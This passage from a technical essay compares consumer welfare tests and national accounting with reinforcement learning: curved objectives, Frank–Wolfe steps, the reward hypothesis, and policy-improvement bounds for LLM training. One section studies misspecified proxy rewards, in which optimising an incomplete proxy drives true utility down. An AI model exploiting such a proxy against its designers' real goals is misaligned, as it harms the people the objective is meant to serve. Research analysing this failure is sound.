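The left-hand side is the change in return with the gradient at the new policy as the rewards, and the right-hand side is the change with the gradient at the old policy. A rise in return under the new gradient therefore proves an improvement, while a rise under the old gradient is necessary for an improvement but not sufficient, as in the consumer's new-weight and old-weight tests. Afriat's inequalities have the same form, with λp in place of the gradient.

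The proof doesn't require anyone to have chosen either policy. The consumer's choices showed that prices matched preferences, whereas here we assume that the rewards match F. That assumption is hard for a designer to satisfy, but the result is stronger. It establishes the direction of the gain and also bounds its size, because F measures value in fixed units. If only the direction matters, the rewards can be any positive multiple of the gradient, with or without potential-based shaping.

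### An example with a curved objective

Suppose again that there is one state and three actions. Let a and b be the shares of the first two actions, and let F = √(ab), which is the earlier consumer's utility with shares in place of goods. The gradient is (b, a, 0) divided by 2√(ab), so the simpler rewards (b, a, 0) rank policies in the same order as the gradient does.

At the policy (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), F is 0.2 and the rewards are (0.1, 0.4, 0), so the return is 0.08. Changing the policy to (0.05, 0.6, 0.35) raises the return at these rewards to 0.245 but lowers F to 0.173. The rewards at the new policy are (0.6, 0.05, 0). With these rewards, the return falls from 0.245 under the old policy to 0.06 under the new one, so the change fails the new-weight test.

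A tenth of the same move leads to (0.365, 0.15, 0.485) and raises F to 0.234. The table uses the exact gradients, so the changes in its last three columns are in the same units as F.

| Part of the move | Shares a and b | Change at new gradient | Change in F | Change at old gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.365, 0.15 | +0.028 | +0.034 | +0.041 |
| 50% | 0.225, 0.35 | −0.009 | +0.081 | +0.206 |
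| 100% | 0.05, 0.6 | −0.534 | −0.027 | +0.413 |

F rises for the first 47% of the move and then falls, dropping below its starting value after 94%. The new-weight test measures the slope of F at the new policy, so it passes until F peaks and fails after that. The old-weight test passes for the whole move, even where F is below its starting value.

A designer who fixes the rewards before training relies on the old-weight test, even if those rewards are exactly right for the initial policy. To prove an improvement, the designer would have to recompute the rewards at the trained policy and use them to compare the two policies.

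Training to the optimum under the rewards (0.1, 0.4, 0) is worse still, because the best policy always takes action two, which gives F its lowest value, 0. Better fixed rewards don't solve the problem. The policy that maximises F is (0.5, 0.5, 0), where the gradient gives actions one and two equal rewards. But under those rewards, always taking action one is also optimal, and F is 0 there too. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some concave objectives, no fixed reward function has the same optimal policies as the objective. That is true here because every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, and every deterministic policy in this example has an F of 0.

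### Safe steps and the Frank–Wolfe method

How far it is safe to go depends on how quickly the gradient changes. F is smooth with constant L if the gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Write d = y − x for the full move and g = ∇F(x) · d for the rise at the old gradient. After a fraction s of the move, the slope of F is still at least g − sL‖d‖². Adding up the slope from the start to a fraction η gives

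F(x + ηd) − F(x) ≥ ηg − ½η²L‖d‖²

If g is positive, every step with η below 2g/(L‖d‖²) therefore raises F. The guaranteed gain is largest at half that limit, η = g/(L‖d‖²), or at the full move, η = 1, if that value exceeds 1.

In the example, g is 0.4125. The function √(ab) has no single L, because its gradient grows without limit as either share approaches zero. Along this move, however, its slope changes at a rate of at most 2.66, so we can use 2.66 in place of L‖d‖². Any step of up to 31% of the move is then safe, and a step of 16% has the largest guaranteed gain, 0.032. The actual gain from that step is higher, 0.048, because the guarantee is calculated as if F bent as sharply everywhere as it does at the end of the move.

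The Frank–Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, strings such steps together. Hazan and colleagues apply it to occupancy measures by repeating three operations:

1. Calculate the gradient of F at the current occupancies and use it as the reward.
2. Find an optimal policy for that reward with any ordinary method.
3. Move a fraction η of the way towards that policy's occupancies.

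The third operation needs no new training, because drawing one of the robot's policies at random before each run mixes their occupancies in the same proportions. Averaging the policies' action probabilities would not do this. Hazan and colleagues use entropy to measure how evenly a policy visits the states, and they show that it is not a concave function of the action probabilities.

Starting from (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), the method moves first towards always taking action two, then towards always taking action one, and keeps alternating. Each of these target policies has an F of 0, but with the best step size each time, F rises from 0.2 to 0.333, 0.401 and 0.429, approaching its maximum of 0.5.

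This follows from the old-gradient inequality, which for the best policy x* gives F(x*) − F(x) ≤ ∇F(x) · (x* − x). The policy from the second operation gains at least as much as x* under these rewards. A step of η therefore closes at least a fraction η of the remaining gap, minus a curvature term proportional to η². Hazan and colleagues prove that if F has smoothness constant β and gradients no larger than B, steps of 0.1ε/β come within ε of the maximum after (10β/ε) log(10B/ε) rounds, even if the first two operations are slightly inaccurate. In their experiments with a simulated car, pendulum and four-legged robot, entropy rose steadily from round to round.

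A common default step size is 2/(t + 2) at round t, starting from t = 0, but *Boosting Frank-Wolfe by Chasing Gradients* (2020) points out that it doesn't guarantee progress in every round. The first step is the full move, which in the example brings F to 0. The step size g/(L‖d‖²) avoids this problem, but *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that it requires a good estimate of L.

The method can also fail if F has a kink. Suppose F is the smaller of a and b, and the policy is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Any step towards action one reduces b, and any step towards action two reduces a, so both lower F. But moving towards an equal mixture of the two would raise it. *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rejects the Frank–Wolfe method for this reason when its objective is the smallest of many terms. Entropy isn't smooth either, so Hazan and colleagues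 add a small constant inside its logarithm.

### The case for a linear objective

An argument from expected utility suggests that true objectives should be linear after all. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask when a goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything that happens in a run. Four standard axioms, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, apply to these preferences:

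- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable, though they may tie.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance p of A and otherwise C is at least as good as a chance p of B and otherwise C, and the reverse also holds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank distributions by the expected value of some utility function on histories. An expected value is linear in the probabilities, so the objective is also linear in them.

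The argument relies mostly on independence. In their example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. √(ab) breaks this rule when a and b are the expected frequencies of two actions. Always taking action one and always taking action two are both worth 0. If we mix each equally with always taking action one, the two mixtures should also be worth the same under independence, but the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 0.5.

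This argument makes the objective linear in the probabilities of whole histories, which is not the same as being linear in occupancies. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. It requires that an experience t at the start of a history only rescales how strongly one continuation is preferred to another, by a discount γ(t). The utility of t followed by a history h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

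The householder may violate the fifth axiom while satisfying the other four. This happens if they would rather have the hall cleaned next when the kitchen has already been cleaned, but the kitchen cleaned next when the hall has, because their preference about the next room then reverses depending on which room has already been cleaned.

Critics have also challenged the first four axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a reward function can express only goals that allow every pair of outcomes to be compared. Constrained goals conflict with independence. Suppose a delivery firm wants the highest average profit with average emissions of at most 1 per run. Route A has a profit of 1 and emissions of 1, and route B has a profit of 3 and emissions of 2. The firm prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose its vans stay at the depot on half of all runs, with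 no profit or emissions. B then meets the limit and earns 1.5 on average, against 0.5 for A, so the firm now prefers B.

Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that constrained goals don't always meet their conditions. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that such goals are real and a single reward can't capture them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It applies the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment, which makes rewards for acting unpredictably consistent with the axioms.

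Independence is persuasive when only one of the possible outcomes will happen, because a banana that someone might have had doesn't improve their apple. It is less persuasive for the delivery firm, whose clean and dirty runs all happen and add to the same pollution. We can treat the combined history of all the runs as one outcome, with a utility that is curved in total emissions. With many independent runs, the total is nearly certain, so the expected utility of the combined history is close to F at the expected frequencies. A concave F over occupancies can therefore be consistent with expected utility when a policy runs many times and only the totals matter.

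### Variety within a run and across runs

Suppose a robot cook serves one meal a day, either bread or fruit. Under one policy, it tosses a coin at the start of each run and serves the same food throughout. Under another, it serves bread and fruit equally often in every run. The expected frequency of each food is one half under both policies, so √(ab) calculated from the expected frequencies is 0.5 for both. But a diner in a single run of the first policy eats only bread or only fruit, so √(ab) for that diner's meals is 0, compared with 0.5 under the second policy.

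The expected frequencies are enough for a supplier who feeds thousands of diners and cares only about total stocks. For a single diner, we must calculate F for each run and then average the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a company that processes many videos a day and a patient who has a treatment once.

The Frank–Wolfe method can produce the coin-tossing cook because it mixes whole runs. The guarantee in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also applies to the occupancies of a mixture of policies, so it doesn't ensure that each run is varied.

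For a concave F, the average value of single runs is never more than the value of the average run, and the gap depends on how much runs differ. Suppose F is 1 − a² − b², the chance that two meals drawn at random (with replacement) are different. The average run of the coin-tossing cook is worth 0.5. If we pool the meals from K runs before calculating F, the expected value is 0.5 − 0.5/K, which is 0 for one run and 0.45 for ten. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) proves a lower bound on this gap for objectives that curve by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The bound is proportional to the variance of the occupancies between runs, divided by K.

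The two gradient tests can't detect this problem. If the cook switches from serving both foods in every run to tossing a coin, the diner's F falls from 0.5 to 0, but the occupancies don't change, so both tests show a change of exactly zero.

### How memory restores linearity

If the diminishing returns occur within a run, the robot can treat its history as part of the state. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, build this larger problem for runs of T steps. Each new state is a complete history so far. The reward is 0 until the last step and then equals F for the frequencies in that history. The expected return is

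Σₕ P(h) F(frequencies in h)

which is the average of F over single runs. It is linear in the probabilities of histories, as the expected-utility argument requires, although F itself is curved.

Over two days, √(ab) is 0.5 if the cook serves one meal of each kind and 0 otherwise. A cook who remembers yesterday's meal can always serve the other food and get 0.5. A cook who knows neither yesterday's meal nor the date can do no better than toss a coin each day, which gives 0.25 on average.

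In the larger problem, the true objective is an ordinary reward function, so the earlier results for linear true rewards apply. A proxy that assigns fixed but unequal rewards to bread and fruit is not equivalent to the true reward, and the pair is hackable.

The equivalent problem can be very large. With two foods and 30 days there are more than a billion complete histories, and Mutti and colleagues point out that the number grows exponentially with the length of the run. Often a summary of the history is enough. For example, √(ab) doesn't depend on the order of meals, so the cook needs only the day and the number of bread meals so far. Mertens and colleagues add running totals to the state in the same way. For endless runs, *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) also constructs an equivalent ordinary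 problem, and uses a tree search to choose actions as the run unfolds.

Mutti and colleagues tested what happens if a designer optimises F at the expected frequencies but runs the policy only once. In three small environments, with runs of 5 to 12 steps, they compared the resulting policy with one optimised for single runs. In the exploration task, the single-run policy visited the three states equally often in every run. The other policy acted at random in all three states and sometimes visited them unevenly. The single-run policy also did better at avoiding risk and at imitating an expert. Mutti and colleagues chose the simplest environments they could, so the results show that the error can be substantial but not how large it usually is.

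They also prove that the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the number of runs n grows. They suggested that the difference would fade in endless runs, but Santos and colleagues disprove this with an agent whose first action leads permanently to one of two states, so a run never becomes varied, however long it lasts.

A single problem can contain several kinds of curvature. Mertens and colleagues describe a workplace where toxic exposure does harm through a single day's dose, a month's total and a long-run average. In their numerical model, harm rises most steeply at a daily dose of 25 and a monthly dose of 400. The most skilled worker receives about 17.5 a day from the most toxic task, which is below 25 but adds up to about 525 over 30 days, well above 400. A reward calculated separately for each day would leave out the monthly harm, and a limit on only the monthly total could allow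 one very dangerous day.

These dose curves are S-shaped, so they aren't concave everywhere. Above a monthly dose of 400, each further unit does less harm than the one before. The gradient inequalities can fail there, because F may rise above its tangent. Memory still makes the objective linear, because that construction works for any F.

### Rewards that omit something of value

A designer may also leave out part of what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a human who cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. They make the following assumptions:

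- Utility U rises with every attribute.
- A continuous function C limits which states are feasible, and it rises with every attribute, so at the limit more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes, and the robot eventually pushes it to its maximum, or upwards without limit if it has none.

If the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one.

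Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when this must be bad for the human. Suppose that, for every level of utility, the feasible states worth at least that much form a bounded set. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If any of these sets is unbounded, some incomplete proxy can be optimised along a path that avoids this result.

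Their example is a content platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the platform starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where utility is 16. As the robot shifts resources equally towards the first two attributes, utility rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). It then falls to 14.1 at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where the proxy reaches its maximum.

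Utility is linear in this example, so diminishing utility can't be the cause. The cost of each attribute rises instead, because adding a unit to a larger number increases its square by more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two effects in what they call sensitivity, the marginal utility of an attribute divided by its marginal cost:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In this example, each attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and only 0.07 for diversity, so the robot moves resources to where they do more good. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and beyond that point the included attributes have lower sensitivities than the others. The main theorem's condition holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, provided that utility and cost are sums of separate terms and marginal costs stay above some positive amount.

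With diminishing returns, leaving any attribute out of the proxy eventually does harm, but when the rates of exchange are constant, the result depends on which attribute the designer left out. Suppose utility is 2x + y, x + y can't exceed 10, and the proxy counts only x. Every unit that the robot moves from y to x then raises utility by 1. If utility is x + 2y instead, every such move lowers it by 1.

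The theorem's unlimited harm doesn't carry over directly to occupancies, which can't be negative and have a fixed total. Suppose a proxy rewards only action one, while the true objective is F = √(ab), where a and b are the shares of actions one and two. Training starts from (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). If it first replaces action three with action one, F rises from 0.2 to 0.3 at (0.9, 0.1, 0). F then falls to 0, its minimum, as action two disappears. Unlimited harm would require an objective such as log a + log b, which falls indefinitely as either share approaches zero.

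Diminishing returns aren't necessary for severe harm either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which both the true reward and the proxy are linear. An agent can reach a very valuable goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives even a small reward to a state that is only a step towards the goal, the agent may do best under the proxy by staying in that state forever. A slight error in one reward is enough to cause this, even if the proxy leaves nothing out.

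Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a local guarantee when U is concave and C is convex. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the robot doesn't reduce the others more than it needs to, then every sufficiently small change that raises the proxy also raises utility. On the content platform, the proxy of revenue and engagement meets the first condition at (1, 1, 7, 7), but would no longer meet it at (5, 5, 5, 5). Without the second condition, the robot could give up a great deal of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, so even brief optimisation could do harm.

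## Small changes and large changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's last guarantee covers only sufficiently small changes. Economists have a similar result for a single consumer. If a change is small enough, a rise in the value of consumption at old prices is sufficient for the consumer to be better off. For large changes, such a rise is necessary but not sufficient.

### The local test and its exception at corners

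A consumer's bundle is interior if they buy some of every good. As Fleurbaey states the result, a very small change from an interior bundle is an improvement if and only if its value at current prices is positive. This assumes that utility is smooth and that the consumer chose the bundle freely at those prices. If a penny spent on bread added more utility than a penny spent on cloth, the consumer would already have bought more bread and less cloth. At the chosen bundle, a penny therefore adds the same utility whichever good they spend it on, so marginal utilities are proportional to prices:

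∂U/∂qᵢ = λpᵢ

Here λ is the extra utility per unit of additional money. A small change d changes utility by about λ p · d, which has the same sign as the change's value, p · d.

The earlier consumer's utility, √(xy), falls from 4 to 3 when they move from (4, 4) to (9, 1), although (9, 1) costs more at the old prices of (1, 1). A quarter of the way through the move, at (5.25, 3.25), utility is 4.13, and any step of up to 53% of the move raises utility. For a move towards (7, 1.1), which costs only 0.1 more than (4, 4), the limit is 4.6%. So no single step size is small enough to guarantee an improvement for every change that costs more at the old prices.

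The test can fail at a corner, where the consumer doesn't buy some of the goods. Suppose a consumer has utility x + y/2 and 8 to spend at prices (1, 1). They buy (8, 0), because the second good costs as much per unit as the first but gives half the utility. Moving them to (7.5, 0.8) raises the value of their bundle to 8.3 and lowers their utility to 7.9. Any smaller change in the same direction also raises value and lowers utility.

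Weitzman (2001), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Welfare Accounting*, gives the general condition that the marginal utility of each good is at most λ times its price, with equality for goods the consumer buys. Market prices can therefore overstate the worth of an unbought good but never understate it. At a corner, a rise in the measure at old prices is still necessary for an improvement, but it isn't sufficient even for the smallest changes.

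We can correct the error by using a reservation price. Diewert (2021), in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*, describes this as a price just high enough that consumers don't buy the good. Here the second good's reservation price is 1/2, and at prices (1, 1/2) the value of the bundle falls from 8 to 7.9. But purchases at the original prices show only that the reservation price is no higher than 1.

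Deterministic policies have the same problem because they are at vertices. If such a policy is optimal, we can infer that the actions it doesn't use are no better than the ones it does, but not how much worse they are.

Suppose a robot chooses between two tasks with true rewards of 3 and 2, and must spend a tenth of its steps recharging, which earns 0. It always chooses the first task, so the shares of its steps spent on the first task, the second task and recharging are (0.9, 0, 0.1). A designer knows the rewards for the first task and recharging, and guesses 2.9 for the second task, which is consistent with the robot's behaviour. An upgrade then changes the shares to (0.85, 0.06, 0.09). The designer calculates that the return has risen from 2.7 to 2.724, but it has really fallen to 2.67. Both the calculated and true returns are linear in the shares, so a smaller version of the same change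 would also raise the first and lower the second.

The upgrade matters in this example because it changes the feasible set. The old policy was optimal under both sets of rewards, so no other policy in the old feasible set could have raised either return.

### Why averaging the two indexes is not enough

For large changes, the old-weight and new-weight tests can leave the result open, and averaging the two indexes may not settle it because different averages can give opposite results. Suppose a consumer buys 100 units of each of two goods at prices (1, 1), then buys 149 and 71 units at prices (1, 3). At old prices the value rises from 200 to 220, an index of 1.10. At new prices it falls from 400 to 362, an index of 0.905. The geometric mean of the two indexes is 0.998, suggesting a small loss, while the arithmetic mean is 1.0025, suggesting a small gain.

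Theorists have justified both averages. The geometric mean, called the Fisher index, is the best-known superlative index. Diewert calls an index superlative if it is exactly right for a flexible family of utility functions. A family is flexible if, for any bundle and any smooth utility function that leads the consumer to buy goods in the same proportions at every income, some member of the family has the same value, slopes and curvature near that bundle. Fleurbaey reports a similar justification for using a formula based on the arithmetic mean to measure gains in money.

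An average can be exactly right for one consumer and wrong for another. When the consumer with utility √(xy) moves from (4, 4) to (9, 1), the two indexes are 1.25 and 0.45. Their geometric mean is 0.75, which is exactly the ratio of the utilities, 3/4. But consider two other consumers, whose utilities are

- consumer A: the smaller of x + y − 200 and x + 3y − 352
- consumer B: the smaller of x + y − 200 and x + 3y − 372

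For both consumers, (100, 100) is a best affordable bundle at the old prices and (149, 71) is a best affordable bundle at the new ones. A's utility rises from 0 to 10, while B's falls from 0 to −10. Because they face the same prices and buy the same bundles, any formula that uses only prices and purchases gives the same answer for both, and that answer has the wrong sign for one of them.

Fleurbaey makes this point generally and adds that price and quantity data can't always determine the sign of a welfare change "even locally". The averages can fall on opposite sides of 1 however close both indexes are to 1, as they do when the indexes are 1.01 and 0.99005. The approximation errors shrink as the change gets smaller, but the gain or loss may shrink just as fast.

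This is consistent with the local test, which fixes a direction of change that has a positive value at current prices and then makes the step smaller. With smooth preferences, both indexes exceed 1 once the step is small enough. But as cases of disagreement get smaller, the direction of change turns towards the budget line, along which value doesn't change.

To tell whether a large change makes a consumer better off, an economist needs to know what the consumer would have bought at the prices in between. Hammond (1994), in *Money Metric Measures of Individual and Social Welfare Allowing for Environmental Externalities*, follows a path of prices and calculates the income that would keep the consumer equally well off at each point. As prices change by dp, that income changes by dp · q, where q is what the consumer would buy at those prices with that income.

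For the consumer who ends up with (9, 1), the path runs from prices (1, 9), where they have an income of 18, back to prices (1, 1). They always spend half their income m on the second good, so

dm/dp₂ = m/(2p₂)

The solution is proportional to √p₂, so as p₂ falls from 9 to 1, the required income falls from 18 to 6. The new bundle is therefore only as good as an income of 6 at the old prices. The consumer used to have 8 at those prices, so they are worse off. The calculation needs the whole demand function, not just two purchases. Chained indexes approximate such a path from a series of observed purchases. Hammond warns that a common alternative, based on the least spending needed to reach a given utility, can give wrong answers at corners.

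### Net product and the future

So far, each change has affected consumption in only one period. Net national product is the value of a country's consumption plus its net investment, which is what it adds to its capital stocks minus what it uses up. A country can raise consumption now by running down these stocks, so to judge whether it is better off, we need to know what the stocks are worth to future consumers.

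Samuelson argued in 1961 that welfare over time depends so much on the future that no measure of current income could capture it. *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy* (Weitzman 1976) gives conditions under which a measure of current income can. Let Z be the present value of all future consumption at a constant discount rate δ, and suppose Z depends only on the current stocks S. The accounting price p of a stock is the amount one more unit of it would add to Z.

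There are two ways to calculate how fast Z changes. As time passes, future consumption gets closer, which adds δZ, while current consumption C drops out of the future. The rate of change is therefore δZ − C. But Z depends only on the stocks, so its rate of change is also the value of net investment, p · dS/dt. Setting the two equal gives

δZ = C + p · dS/dt

The right-hand side is net product. It equals the constant level of consumption that, if it lasted forever, would have the same present value as the actual path.

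For example, suppose a country has a capital stock of 100 and a net product of 5 a year, of which it consumes 3 and invests 2. The stock, net product and consumption all grow at 2% a year. With a discount rate of 5%, the present value of future consumption is 3/(0.05 − 0.02) = 100. Consuming a constant 5 a year, equal to the country's current net product, would have the same present value, 5/0.05 = 100.

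The result depends on several assumptions:

- Welfare is the sum of utilities discounted at a constant rate, and utility equals the value of consumption.
- The accounts include every stock that affects future consumption, including natural resources and knowledge.
- Technology doesn't improve merely because time passes.
- The economy follows an optimal path, so that competitive market prices equal accounting prices.

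Critics object to the first assumption because it gives no extra weight to poorer generations. Weitzman and Löfgren (1997), in *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable*, relax the third to allow for technical progress that makes labour more productive. Fleurbaey shows that the equation doesn't require the last assumption if the economy follows a consistent rule for what to do with given stocks. But without that assumption, market prices may differ from accounting prices, and someone has to estimate the accounting prices, which still depend on the future that worried Samuelson.

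Reinforcement learning has the same equation in discrete time. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards. Bellman's equation states that it equals the current reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state s′. Subtracting γV(s) from both sides gives

(1 − γ)V(s) = R(s, a) + γ(E[V(s′)] − V(s))

The left-hand side corresponds to interest on wealth, the reward to consumption, and the expected gain in value to net investment. In the two-room example, with a discount factor of 1/2, the policy of going to the kitchen and cleaning there has a value of 3 in the hall and 6 in the kitchen. In the hall, the left-hand side is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. The reward for leaving is 0 and the gain in value is 1/2 × (6 − 3) = 1.5, so all of that step's product is investment. This equation holds for any fixed policy, good or bad, as does Fleurbaey's version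 of the national equation.

A country's stocks change only slightly in a short time, so a price for each stock is enough to value the change. But a robot jumps from one state to another, so we need the values of both states to value the change.

A rise in net product is evidence of a gain only if we also update the prices of investment. Asheim (2006), in *Can NNP be used for welfare comparisons?*, shows why. Since net product equals δZ, it grows exactly when Z grows. But part of its growth comes from changes in accounting prices:

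growth in net product = dC/dt + p · d²S/dt² + dp/dt · dS/dt

A comparison at fixed prices leaves out the last term. For example, suppose a country adds 10 machines a year, each worth 1 unit of consumption, and extracts 1 unit of oil a year from a limited reserve. Oil is worth 11 per unit and the interest rate is 5%. Net investment is 10 − 11 = −1, so welfare is falling. The new machines raise output, and therefore net product at fixed prices, by 0.5 a year. But on an efficient path, the price of an exhaustible resource rises at the rate of interest, so the charge for using oil rises by 0.55 a year. With updated prices, net product changes by 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05 a year, which equals the interest rate times net investment.

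Asheim proves that such cases occur even on an optimal path. In a standard model with machines and an exhaustible resource, net product at fixed prices can still be growing just after welfare has begun to fall. The remedy is to deflate net product by an index of consumer prices only, because an index that also includes investment prices would cancel the revaluation. Growth in net product deflated this way indicates rising welfare even if utility is curved, provided that the real interest rate is positive.

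These comparisons are local in time. Weitzman's 2001 paper shows that the difference in welfare between two very different economies depends on the difference in real net product plus consumer surplus, an area measured from the demand curve. The result assumes that both economies follow optimal paths and share the same preferences. Like Hammond's method, it requires knowing demand at prices between the two observed sets.

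### Judging a new policy by old visits

A designer with the correct reward function can still misjudge a change of policy, because the new policy's return depends on how often it visits each state. Before running it, the designer has data only on how often the old policy visits each state.

The advantage A(s, a) is the gain from taking action a once in state s and then returning to the old policy π:

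A(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

This is the original reward after potential-based shaping, with V as the potential. Shaping lowers every return by the potential of the starting state, and here that is J(π), the return of the old policy. The return of any new policy π′, with occupancies x′, therefore satisfies

J(π′) − J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ x′(s, a) A(s, a)

This is the performance difference lemma. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves it by adding and subtracting V at every step of a run. The lemma is exact for changes of any size, but it uses the new policy's occupancies.

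The policy improvement theorem follows immediately. If the new policy's actions have an average advantage of at least zero in every state, every state contributes a non-negative amount to the sum, so the return can't fall. If the average is also positive in some state that the new policy visits, the return rises. This result applies to changes of any size and doesn't require knowing the new occupancies, but the condition must hold in every state the new policy might visit, including states the old policy never visited.

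Suppose a robot starts with a choice between "stay", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and "go", which gives no reward and leads to a second state. There it chooses between "good", which gives a reward of 2, and "bad", which gives 0. Rewards are not discounted. The old policy chooses "stay", for a return of 1, and would choose "good" if it reached the second state. The new policy chooses "go" and then "bad".

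| State | Old choice | New choice | Advantage of new choice | Old visits | New visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Stay | Go | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Good | Bad | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The change scores 1 × 1 + 0 × (−2) = +1 when weighted by the old visits and 1 − 2 = −1 when weighted by the new visits. The second figure is correct because the return falls from 1 to 0.

The error resembles the one in net product at fixed prices. Going is an investment in reaching the second state, which was worth 2 while the robot planned to choose good. Under the new policy that state is worth 0, but the calculation at old visits still uses 2 as the value of the investment.

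Old visits give the right answer if we use the new policy's values. To show this, we apply the lemma with the two policies swapped. Both states have a value of 0 under the new policy, so staying has an advantage of +1, and the old policy earns 1 more than the new one. An exact comparison combines old visits with new values or new visits with old values. Price and quantity indexes have to be paired in the same way, since multiplying an old-weight price index by a new-weight quantity index gives the exact change in spending.

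The calculation with old visits and old values can also miss improvements. Suppose the old policy stays, but would choose bad if it went, and the new policy goes and chooses good. Going has an advantage of −1, and choosing good has an advantage of +2 in a state that the old policy never visits. The change therefore scores −1, but the return rises from 1 to 2. Unlike the consumer's old-weight test, this calculation can be wrong whether it shows a rise or a fall.

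Kakade and Langford give an example in which this hinders learning. A robot moves between two states, and as it learns to do better in one, it visits the other less often. The share of time it spends in the second state falls from one in five to as little as one in ten million, so it learns almost nothing there and its average reward stays level for a long time. They propose starting runs from a wide range of states. In the two-step example, if half the runs start in the second state, the robot soon learns to choose good there, and going then becomes worthwhile.

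### How large a step is safe

The comparison at old visits is reliable for small enough changes if it predicts a gain. Suppose that in each state the robot follows the new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. In the first two-step example, where the new policy is to go and choose bad, the return is

(1 − α) × 1 + α(1 − α) × 2 = 1 + α − 2α²

The predicted gain is α, and the error is 2α², because the robot loses 2 only if it both goes and chooses bad. The actual gain is therefore α − 2α², which is positive for α between 0 and 1/2 and reaches its maximum of 1/8 at α = 1/4.

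Kakade and Langford prove a general limit on the error. Let g be the gain that old visits predict for a full switch, and let ε be the largest average advantage of the new policy's actions in any state, ignoring its sign. Then

J(new) − J(old) ≥ αg − 2α²γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))]

At step t, the probability that the robot has followed only the old policy so far is (1 − α)ᵗ. If it has, its state has the same distribution as under the old policy, so the prediction is right. Otherwise, it may be in a state where the new action does harm, and it may have missed a state where the new action would have helped. Each possibility can make the prediction too high by at most ε, so the penalty contains a factor of 2.

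The same argument guarantees a gain of at least α − 4α² in the two-step example, which is positive for α below 1/4. The real limit is 1/2, because the robot can lose only by arriving in the second state, so half the penalty is unnecessary. Kakade and Langford state that their bound is exact for every α in some two-state problem, so it can't be improved without more information about the problem.

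They also give a simple rule for choosing the step. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R, and multiply all values by 1 − γ so that they lie in the same range. If 𝔸 is the average advantage of the new policy at the old visits, a step of

α = (1 − γ)𝔸 / 4R

guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/8R. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is only 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, repeats such steps until it can no longer find a policy with a large enough advantage. If it stops looking for advantages below about 0.1, it needs at most 7,200 rounds, with high probability. The guarantee holds for the range of starting states used in training. The final policy may still be far from optimal if an optimal policy spends most of its time in states that the trained one rarely visits.

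For small α, the penalty grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds the same growth for runs of a fixed length without discounting. This matters for language models, which often produce thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), one at a time. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the original bound is useless when γ is 1, because its penalty becomes infinite, and derives a version for texts of limited length.

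*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how weak the standard bound becomes for long texts. It uses KL divergence to measure how much the old and new probabilities of the next token differ, with zero meaning they are identical. If the KL divergence is at most δ after every possible beginning of a text, the error for a text of T tokens is at most T(T − 1)δ. For 4,096 tokens and a δ of 0.0001, this bound is about 1,677, but the true return can't change by more than 1 because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

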